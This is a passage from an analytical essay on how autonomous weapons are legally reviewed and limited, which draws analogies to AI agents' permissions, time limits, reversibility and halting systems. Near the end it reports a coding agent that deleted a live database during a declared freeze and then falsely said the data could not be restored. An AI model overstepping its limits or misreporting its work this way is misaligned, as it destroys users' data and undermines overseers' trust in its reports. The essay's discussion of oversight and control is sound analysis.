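Officials have since become less forthcoming. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about whether any weapon had been through the process, during which a spokesperson repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons. But in August 2023 a senior Pentagon specialist said that the department had "started that process", and indicated that the details were classified. The remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review by then,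 but the specialist did not say which one or whether officials had approved it.

No later count appears to be public. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. Members of Congress may know more, because a law requires the department to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Just Security wrote that there were no known reports that the US military had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no known official denial.

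The directive does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to the military news outlet Breaking Defense. The revision added the flowchart and the working group, mainly to make the existing process easier to follow.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum does not specify the changes. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for rigorous testing and for AI systems that people can monitor and correct.

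The order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Two former Pentagon officials quoted in Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) saw the dispute reflected in the memorandum. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and make sure that no supplier can switch off an AI system that troops depend on.

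Some Democrats in Congress feared that the update would weaken the safeguards. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on weapons that work reliably.

Others wanted the directive to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the decision to strike is moving from individual drones to the software that directs many drones at once. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can select and engage targets after activation, whether it is part of a munition or runs as command software. The review would then cover whichever part of the system makes the decision. It would also be harder to determine what counts as a single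 weapon, a problem that lawyers already face with Iron Dome.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. A separate law requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but that does not guarantee a public announcement. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest version whose contents are known for certain.

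The military is preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with plans for a new command meant to unite the services' drone programmes. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Most drones need no senior review while operators choose their targets. But if the command wants drones that keep fighting after they lose their radio link, more of them may have to select targets without an operator, and the three officials could have far more to review than before 2019.

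### The Senate's draft law

The department can change a directive without a vote in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review into law in its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which it finished on 10 June 2026. Much of the language came from Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The Arms Control Association describes additions to the existing rules that would require autonomous weapons to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The directive's ethical principles for AI similarly call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A firm legal requirement could go further and might rule out a weapon like the original Harpy.

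The draft would also create a register of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The directive already requires monitoring of weapons after fielding but does not provide for a shared record. Officials considering a new weapon could use the register to learn from one in another programme that almost struck the wrong target. The register's value would depend on whether units reported near misses, which are easy to keep quiet about because nobody was hurt.

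Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure these weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

According to NOTUS, the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor in June 2026. Both houses of Congress would have to agree on a text before the register or any other requirement could become law.

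## How long a decision made at launch stays valid

Even if a weapon passes every review and its crew follows every condition, it may still strike unlawfully because the facts changed after launch. Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at noon, knowing that no civilians are near the enemy's radars. By the time a radar starts transmitting at six, a family fleeing the fighting may have camped beside it, or the soldiers who operate it may have surrendered.

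Under the time-lag criterion, a reviewer considers how much time can pass between activation and a strike, and how likely the facts behind the launch decision are to change in the meantime. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describe autonomous weapons as "time-delay weapons". They found that governments had not yet worked out how long a delay the law allows. The prevailing view was that someone has to make the legal judgement closer to the strike the faster the surroundings change and the more likely civilians are to be there.

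### Duration, area, number of strikes and speed

The longer a mission lasts, the more time the facts have to change. A larger area has more places where they can change and more objects that might trigger a strike. The more strikes a weapon can make, the more harm one outdated decision can do. The CAPTOR sea mine could wait long after the crew that laid it had left, but each mine released only one torpedo. The CBU-105 bomb attacks soon after release, but it scatters 40 warheads.

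A system that acts fast may still be acting on an old launch decision. A tank's protection system may react to a rocket in less than a millisecond, but if the crew switched it on at dawn, the decision behind the shot may be hours old. The system's speed also leaves people less time to intervene.

The ICRC wants a treaty to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. A tight limit on one of these may not make up for a loose limit on another. For example, an hour over a busy town could bring more relevant changes than a week in deep water where only submarines go.

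### When an attack begins

Most of the rules that protect civilians during fighting apply to "attacks". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but it does not specify when one begins or ends. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but an attack with a Harpy could begin when technicians load the signal library, when the crew launches the aircraft, when it starts searching, or when it selects a radar.

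The ICRC thinks an attack begins at activation, when the weapon stops needing a person. It counts each time the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, but dates them all from activation. It therefore expects the crew to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, allowing for any relevant change they could reasonably foresee. If civilian lorries in the area could be expected to trigger a weapon meant for troop carriers, activating it there is an indiscriminate attack.

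The ICRC argues that people must make the legal assessments, and that they have to do so before activating the weapon because it then selects and strikes targets without them. In support, the ICRC also points to a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from when someone places a mine rather than when it explodes.

The rival view is that each strike is a separate attack that begins when the weapon selects a target. The United States allowed for this view in 2019, when it told the United Nations expert group that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. It added that a single firing might be only part of an attack, so it did not commit to treating each strike as a separate attack.

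If the attack begins at six, the facts at six are the ones that count, and someone or something must check them then. If no operator is watching, the weapon's sensors must check them, but a Harpy's sensors detect radar signals, not families in tents. If the attack begins at noon, the crew may already have broken the law by sending such a weapon to a place where civilians were likely to turn up. The starting point also matters when a reckless launch finds no target, because the launch could be an unlawful attack under the ICRC's view but perhaps no attack at all under the rival view.

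The ICRC's first reason is unlikely to persuade a government that would let machines carry out part of the legal assessment, because it assumes that machines may not do so. The comparison with mines is harder to dismiss, since states agreed to the wording of the mines treaty. But a mine is dangerous where someone lays it. Some weapons fly a long way before they start searching, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that these may be an exception.

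They also point out that it can be hard to tell a new attack from the continuation of an old one. The original assessment may still be enough if an operator suspends a mission and then resumes it, but changing the target profile in flight may start a new attack, which would presumably need a new assessment.

Another dispute is whether a commander may judge several strikes together when assessing proportionality. Destroying one radar may bring little military advantage, while destroying ten could open a path for aircraft. Several states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, hold that the advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for loitering munitions that hunt radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system. But it insists that the attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and that unrelated strikes need separate assessments.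 Without such limits, a commander could justify civilian deaths by citing what the weapon might achieve later.

### Time limits in the treaties on mines

States have set time limits for weapons that act by themselves since 1907, when they agreed a convention on sea mines at The Hague. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, usually called Amended Protocol II, added more detailed limits for landmines.

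| Weapon | Limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine at sea (1907) | Harmless within one hour | When the person who laid it ceases to control it |
| Anchored contact mine at sea (1907) | Harmless at once | When it breaks loose from its mooring |
| Anti-personnel mine delivered by aircraft or artillery (1996) | No more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days | When it is in place |
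| Anti-vehicle mine delivered by aircraft or artillery (1996) | No number: where feasible, it must stop working once it no longer serves its military purpose | Not specified |

The drafters allowed a drifting mine to stay live while someone controlled it, but required it to become harmless within an hour after that control ended. For anchored mines, states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", and to warn shipping if they stopped watching the mines.

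The limits for anti-personnel mines depend on two mechanisms. One destroys the mine, and the other permanently disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. The limits allow up to 100 of every 1,000 mines to survive the first 30 days, but only one to still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails in 10% of mines, the second can fail in at most 1%.

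The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area and later clear it. Mines that send their fragments in one direction are exempt from the fencing and marking for 72 hours, but only if they are right next to the unit that placed them and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out. In effect, the drafters accepted close supervision in place of an automatic time limit.

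States could not settle on a number as easily for anti-vehicle mines. The "active life" of these mines was one of the most controversial issues in later talks, according to a 2006 document from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The ICRC now proposes nearly the same open-ended wording for autonomous weapons that nobody can deactivate remotely. These weapons would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, and a back-up that stops them working once they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for. This wording suits very different missions, but a weapon is hard to test against a standard without a number.

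These treaties have had mixed success. The 1907 convention applies only if every party to a war has joined it. The article *Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* says that it has never strictly applied in any war and that it effectively leaves out modern mines that a ship can set off without touching them. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law. The 1996 limits on anti-personnel mines still permit a mine to be active for 30 days, during which a soldier or a child could set it off. Most states soon decided that these limits were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban such mines altogether.

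### How fast a decision goes out of date

A simple model shows how the risk grows with time. Suppose there is a constant rate, r, at which something happens that would have led the crew not to launch. If r is 0.02 per hour, this happens once every 50 hours on average. The chance that the launch decision no longer holds after T hours is then

1 − exp(−rT)

To see why, divide the mission into n short intervals. The chance that nothing relevant changes in one interval is about 1 − rT/n. The chance that nothing relevant changes during the whole mission is then about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one relevant change is therefore 1 − exp(−rT).

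| Time since the decision | Slow-changing place (r = 0.02 per hour) | Fast-changing place (r = 0.2 per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 4% | 33% |
| 9 hours, the Harpy NG's endurance | 16% | 83% |
| 24 hours | 38% | 99% |

These rates are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how often launch decisions go out of date. But a reviewer can use the model to turn a tolerance for risk into a time limit. Accepting a 5% chance of an outdated decision would allow about two and a half hours in the slow-changing place but only about 15 minutes in the fast-changing one. The risk also depends on the area searched. If a weapon searches twice the area, and the two halves change independently at the same rate, r doubles, which raises the risk as much as doubling the time would.

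The rate r is rarely constant in practice. Suppose a weapon starts searching near a town at three in the morning, and r is 0.005 per hour until six and 0.1 per hour for the next three hours. The chance of a relevant change is then 1.5% by six but 27% by nine. Nearly all the risk falls in the second half of the mission, so a three-hour limit would be much safer at night than in the morning. An enemy can also change the rate deliberately, for example by moving vehicles as soon as a weapon appears overhead.

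The model also assumes that the decision was correct at launch, so the formula gives a risk of zero at that moment even if the crew relied on an old map. It does not allow for facts that change back, like the status of the civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. It does not measure harm either. A 1% chance of hitting a crowded school may be unacceptable, while a 38% chance of wasting a missile on an abandoned radar may be only a financial concern.

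### Expiring permissions and fresh checks

The user of an AI agent can reduce the same risk by giving the agent less time or by having it recheck the facts. The family that wants a weekend away could let the agent use their bank card only until midnight. After that, it would have to stop or ask before continuing, as a weapon must under the American directive.

The mine treaties suggest two refinements. One is a back-up that works separately from the main limit. If the agent's software is set to stop it at midnight, the bank could also refuse any payment after that time, in case the software fails. The other is to start the time limit when control ends, as with drifting mines. The agent could keep its permission while someone is following its work and lose it an hour after they log off.

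A fresh check just before an irreversible step can help even more, because the risk depends on the age of the information behind the step, not on how long the agent has been running. At a rate of 0.02 per hour, a day-old decision has a 38% chance of being out of date. If the agent checks everything relevant half an hour before it pays, the chance falls to 1%. However, the agent can refresh only the facts it can check. It can look up the room's price and cancellation terms again, but it will not find out that a child has fallen ill unless someone tells it.

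Such checks need not interrupt the work often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public interface for developers. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, and it could not always tell whether they were real or simulated. Even if the true share were several times higher, an agent could check before every irreversible step and still do most of its work without stopping.

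### How long agents work unattended

The same study measured how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

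Stronger agents have come out since then, so these figures probably understate what the most ambitious users do now. They also cover only interactive sessions with one product. Anthropic noted at the time that systems combining several agents could operate for hours.

People who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in, which works only while they are watching.

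These working times differ from the better-known time horizons published by METR, which evaluates AI models, though people sometimes confuse the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at about 12 hours, and as of October it had no figures for newer leading models. METR stresses that the number describes the task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task might take an agent only a few hours.

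An agent may send hundreds of messages in the time a person needs to write a few, so a time limit alone is a poor limit. Whoever authorises the agent may also want to cap the number of payments or messages, as the ICRC would cap the number of strikes.

### Stopping in time

Supervision prevents harm only if people can notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the system before the harm is done. Humanitarian law requires attackers to call off or interrupt an attack, where they can, once they learn that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Some governments conclude that a person must be able to intervene throughout an autonomous weapon's mission, while others think this depends on what is practical at the time.

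According to the ICRC, the law may require a commander to choose a slower weapon if one is available that would let someone intervene and spare civilians. The same reasoning would count against letting an agent pay for a room instantly when it could just as easily reserve the room and pay in the morning.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers, including models in training and evaluation. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output stops too, much as a drifting mine had to become harmless once nobody controlled it.

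Thirty-five seconds is fast enough to interrupt a model that is spending an hour copying files, but too slow to stop a single payment or email, which takes about a second. It also excludes the time people need to notice the problem and decide to intervene, which can be much longer. In August 2026, according to the technology news site TechSpot, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had to pause the activity if they could not rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full time, a 35-second halt would add only about 1% to the delay, so a faster halt would save little time. OpenAI may have become faster at these steps since August.

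Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, and can leave a job half finished. If the family's agent has cancelled one hotel but not yet booked another, stopping it leaves them with nowhere to stay. It is therefore safer to have the agent wait for approval before irreversible steps than to rely on someone to stop it.

Agents have an advantage over most munitions because they can pause and ask. A mine cannot send a question to the soldiers who laid it, and a Harpy in autonomous mode keeps using fuel while it circles. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice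 between approaches.

Asking the family also helps only if someone answers. If they are asleep, the agent needs an instruction for the meantime. For a non-refundable booking, the safest instruction is to wait, even if the family loses the room.

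## What kinds of target or action may be left to the machine

Reviewers need to restrict the kinds of target a weapon may attack as well as the length of its mission, because a short mission offers little protection if the weapon is looking for the wrong kind of target. A bus carrying troops may stop being a lawful target within minutes, whereas a warship will almost certainly still be one a week later. Reviewers therefore have to ask which kinds of object will still be lawful targets when the strike comes, and whether the machine can recognise them.

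### Objects that stay military

Additional Protocol I sets two tests for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

An object that is military by nature usually keeps passing both tests while the fighting lasts. The ICRC gives tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets, warships and military radars as examples. The other three grounds depend on events. A hill may become a military objective because of its location, a hotel because troops are staying in it, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it. When the troops leave the hotel, it becomes a civilian object again, although it looks the same.

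Purpose is the hardest ground to judge from a distance because it depends on the enemy's intentions, such as a general's plan to cross a bridge, which a sensor cannot measure. For objects that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools, the Protocol also requires attackers to presume civilian status when in doubt. A crew that launches a weapon hours before it strikes will nearly always have some doubt about such objects.

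Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets a type of submarine by its sound, shape and course, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. If a weapon instead targets utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. For both reasons, the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

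Even these objects can lose their military value. Destroying a tank in a museum, for example, would bring no military advantage, and the ICRC accepts classification in advance only "to some extent" for such objects. In the model of outdated decisions, a stable class lowers the rate r but does not make it zero. The proposed limit also has a military disadvantage. If an army moved its soldiers in civilian lorries, its opponent could not use autonomous weapons against them and would need a person to select each lorry.

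### Weapons aimed at people

A person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier is a lawful target until they surrender or until wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave them defenceless. A civilian is protected from attack except while taking a direct part in the fighting, and whether an act counts as direct participation can depend on its motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The law may allow an attack on the thief during the theft if the purpose is to help the enemy, but forbids it if the purpose is personal gain.

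Surrender has no agreed sign either. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could select people as targets without a significant risk of breaking the law. If an army used such weapons in large numbers, they might strike everyone trying to surrender, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

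The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict. An official quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) stressed that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. The ICRC's earlier position (2022) also gives an ethical reason, the need "to safeguard humanity", which would remain even if the sensors became excellent. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, adds a concern about fairness, warning that the worst harm will come to people with little means of making such weapons or defending themselves against them.

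Opponents of a ban argue, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin long has, that a machine could do better than frightened soldiers because it does not need to protect itself and can hold its fire when it is unsure. They also point out that the law permits gunners to fire at a trench full of soldiers, even though an artillery shell cannot recognise surrender. Supporters of a ban would answer that the gunners have at least judged that trench at that time, while the crew of an autonomous weapon has judged only the pattern the weapon looks for.

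It is also hard to say exactly when a weapon targets people. A missile that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, but the ICRC's ban would not cover it because the vehicle triggers the strike. By the same reasoning, a weapon that targets motorcycles would count as a weapon against objects, even if the purpose was to kill the riders. The ICRC's separate proposal to limit targets to objects that are military objectives by nature would close most of this gap, so the two proposals work better together.

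One legal argument for a ban is that people must make every legal assessment themselves. Sari replies that nobody can fully classify a target before the machine finds it, so this requirement would rule out autonomous strikes on radars as well as soldiers, and the ICRC does not go that far. But this objection does not answer the ICRC's best argument, a practical one, which is that no list of sensor readings could cover all the ways in which people show that they are out of the fight. Showing that a machine could recognise these signs reliably would weaken the practical argument, but not the ethical one.

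A ban does not look close. In November, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states meeting under the UN weapons convention had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. For now, the American directive permits weapons that select people as targets, subject to senior approval.

### The pattern that stands in for the class

"Enemy tank" is a legal and military concept that a weapon cannot sense directly, so engineers have to translate it into a target profile made of things a sensor can measure. Richard Moyes's *Target Profiles* (2019), written for a British organisation named after Article 36, examines what can go wrong in that translation.

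Moyes divides weapons into two groups, and only the second needs a target profile. In the first, which includes guns and ordinary bombs, a person decides where and when to apply force, and the target can be anything that has a location. In the second, which includes mines, missile-defence systems and the Harpy, a person decides what to apply force to, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when.

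A weapon's target profile rarely matches its intended targets exactly. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms. Its users want to hit enemy soldiers, but farmers, cows and most children over two also fit the profile. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, since few people weigh that much, but a tractor can still set it off.

Engineers can narrow a profile further, but a very narrow one may miss real targets whose readings are slightly unusual. A broad one misses fewer targets but strikes more things that nobody meant to hit, so its users must control more tightly where the weapon operates. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that detects the heat of any vehicle engine, which could cause serious civilian harm on a road that soldiers and civilians share. Commanders therefore need to know everything that fits the profile,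 including things they do not want to attack.

To establish who does what, Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on this kind of object, and establishing that the particular object found is of that kind. With the Harpy, people complete the third task before launch by classifying hostile air-defence radars as lawful targets. The machine does the fourth and shares in the first two.

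The Harpy does a fairly modest share of the targeting work because its target profile closely matches the class of targets it is meant to attack. A hostile radar is a target because it emits signals to find aircraft, and the weapon detects those same signals. Sari contrasts the Harpy with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that uses machine learning to recognise targets in camera images. Normally, an operator assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among several targets.

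That version would rely on visual features that tend to go with artillery, not on whatever makes artillery a lawful target, so the operator's legal decision would be only as good as the match between the two. The weapon would also have to track the chosen vehicle between recognising and striking it, which a Harpy does not have to do because it dives as soon as it confirms a match. Sari adds that if the software could adjust its own profiles during a mission, it would be hard to say whether the machine was still applying the operator's classification or making a new one. Moyes would prohibit weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force.

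### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, states that the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars much as a Harpy does.

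The class of target was acceptable, because an incoming missile is military by nature and destroying it in the air harms nobody else. The problem was the profile used to identify such missiles. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were wide and its rules of engagement were not robust enough.

Another check should have ruled out the Tornado as a target. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded radio query. The Tornado's had failed, and FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a loss of power and that the equipment had appeared to the crew to be working normally. When a battery receives no reply, the aircraft may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transmitter.

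FlightGlobal also reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but the phrase referred to the state of its communications. The soldiers still made the decision to fire, so this was not, strictly speaking, a strike by an autonomous weapon. It is nonetheless a fair test of a target profile, because the crew believed they were under attack and acted on the computer's classification. A person with seconds to decide and little other information may add less protection than one would expect from an organisation chart.

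The two governments explained the accident somewhat differently. The American investigation, as summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failed equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry listed many more causes, including the classification criteria, firing doctrine, crew training and the routing of aircraft, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*.

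Both accounts can be true. If the crew followed the rules and still killed two allies, it was mostly up to the people who set the rules and the profile to fix the problem. A reviewer could have asked what else in the sky over Kuwait would fit the Patriot's criteria. A profile limited to the missiles Iraq was likely to have might have excluded the Tornado, but it would also have risked missing an unfamiliar missile.

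### Why the same sensor suits one place and not another

A reviewer who knows how accurate a sensor is still cannot say what share of its strikes will hit civilians. That also depends on how many civilian objects are around. Suppose a sensor detects 95% of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones, and the weapon strikes every vehicle it flags. If there are E enemy vehicles and C civilian ones, the expected share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles is roughly

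0.01C ÷ (0.01C + 0.95E)

| Enemy vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Enemy vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 10 | 91% |

The sensor is the same in every row. It looks excellent in the desert (first row), but on crowded roads (third row) about half the strikes hit civilian vehicles. In the last row, most of the enemy vehicles have left or been destroyed by earlier strikes, and nearly every strike is a mistake. A weapon can therefore become more dangerous to civilians by destroying its intended targets.

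A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the sensor found all ten enemy vehicles among the thousand civilian ones, half of its strikes would still hit civilian vehicles. Engineers would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 to bring that share down to 1%. Keeping the weapon away from busy roads has the same effect immediately, which is why reviewers attach conditions on where it may be used.

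The calculation assumes that the weapon assesses each vehicle once, but a weapon that circles for hours may assess the same lorry many times and could misidentify it on any pass. Errors also cluster, so the rate can vary from place to place. If the whole 1% comes from one model of lorry that the sensor always misidentifies, the rate will be 20% in a district where a fifth of the vehicles are that model. A reviewer should therefore ask which civilian vehicles the sensor mistakes for military ones, as well as how many.

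### Classes of action

For an AI agent, the counterpart of a class of targets is an action class, a defined kind of action the agent may take. Reading a public web page is about the closest equivalent to a military objective by nature, because it is acceptable in nearly all circumstances and will still be acceptable in six hours. But an agent could reveal a secret by including it in the web address it requests.

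Deleting a database is more like striking the hotel. The same command may delete a test copy or a company's only record of its customers, depending on how people are using the database at the time. That use can change overnight if a programmer connects a test copy to the live website.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

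The freeze was a condition of use that existed only in words, and the agent still had enough access to violate it. Separate databases are more like a limit on a weapon's area of operation, because an agent that can reach only the practice copy cannot delete the live one, however badly it misreads its instructions.

Sari's division of work applies here too. A company can decide in advance that agents may delete old test databases, but the agent then has to decide whether a particular database is one of them. It may judge by the database's name, age or lack of recent use, and these criteria amount to a target profile. A profile based on lack of recent use would wrongly include a database that accountants open once a year.

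The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of abandoned databases and mistakes 1% of active ones for abandoned. If it cleans up a system with 10 abandoned databases and 1,000 active ones, about half of the databases it deletes will be active. If someone first moves the 10 abandoned databases to a separate area, along with 10 active ones by mistake, and the agent cleans up only that area, about 1% of the databases it deletes will be active.

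There may also be classes of action that a company should not leave to an agent at all, just as the ICRC argues that strikes on people should not be left to machines. European data protection law comes close to this by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. As with strikes on soldiers, the concern is partly about errors and partly about whether a machine should make such decisions about a person.

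### Whether someone can undo it

Lawyers sort targets by type partly because strikes can't be undone, which leaves them little else to sort by. Many of an AI agent's actions are reversible, which suggests reversibility as another way to decide what the agent may do alone.

A rule based on reversibility has a clear advantage over one based on type, because it can separate harmless and dangerous actions of the same type. Changing a file, for example, is almost harmless if the system keeps every earlier version and possibly disastrous if it keeps none, but a rule based on type must either forbid both or allow both. A rule based on reversibility also lets the company permit more, because adding a backup can make a dangerous action tolerable.

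But whether an action can be reversed depends on its surroundings, just as a hotel's status does. Lemkin could recover the data only because a working copy existed. If the agent had been able to delete that copy too, the same command would have done permanent damage. The agent also wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. An agent that wrongly believed in a backup would be much more dangerous. Someone should test the backup before the agent starts and keep it where the agent cannot reach it.

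Even a successful reversal can also leave some harm. If a shop's database is restored after five hours, the shop has still lost five hours of orders. An agent can take down a confidential document it published by mistake, but it cannot make people forget what they read. Sending an email to confirm a meeting is irreversible but usually harmless. Asking a person to approve every such email would waste their attention, and they might stop reading the requests carefully.

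It therefore makes sense to consider type, reversibility and the size of the possible harm together.

| Action | What its safety depends on | Can someone undo it? | A cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | Very little | There is usually nothing to undo | Leave it to the agent |
| Editing a shared draft | Whether the system keeps earlier versions | Yes, if it does | Leave it to the agent where it does |
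| Deleting a database | Who is using it, and whether a backup works | Only from the backup | Give the agent access to practice copies only |
| Confirming a meeting by email | The recipient and the wording | No | Allow it for known recipients |
| Paying for a non-refundable room | The family's plans and budget | No | Ask first |

Classifying actions by type is still useful in such a scheme, because software can enforce limits on each type. A payment service can block every transfer, and a database can reject every deletion, without any information about the circumstances. A person usually has to check whether an action can be reversed, and that can change without anyone noticing, for instance when a backup disk fills up. If nobody has checked recently, the agent should have only the permissions it would have if every deletion were final.

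## How predictable a system must be, and what testing can show

A limit on targets or actions protects people only if the system keeps to it. A reviewer who approves a weapon for six hours of use against enemy radars is predicting what it will do in that time, based on test results, knowledge of how it works, or both. Lawyers disagree about whether test results alone are enough when nobody can explain how the system works.

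### Reliability, predictability and understandability

Three properties are easy to confuse:

- Reliability is how often a system does what its designers intended under stated conditions.
- Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what a system will do in the circumstances in which it will be used.
- Understandability is how well a person can explain why the system does it.

An anti-personnel mine can be reliable and easy to understand without being predictable. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes a mine that always explodes when a certain weight presses on it. Its mechanism is simple, but the soldiers who lay it cannot predict who will step on it or when. The same is true of the Harpy, whose crew knows which signals will trigger a dive but not which radar it will hit.

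An unreliable weapon can still be predictable. If one shell in five from an old batch fails to explode, a gunner who knows the failure rate can predict fairly well what a barrage will do. A neural network that sorts pictures of vehicles may also be reliable in every test even though nobody can explain its choices.

The ICRC defines predictability in a narrow sense as knowing the process by which a system works, and in a broad sense as knowing the outcome of using it. Predictability in the broad sense depends heavily on the surroundings, so a commander can make the same weapon more predictable by using it in a smaller area or for a shorter time. Machine learning makes a system less predictable in the narrow sense, and limits on area and time do not remove that unpredictability.

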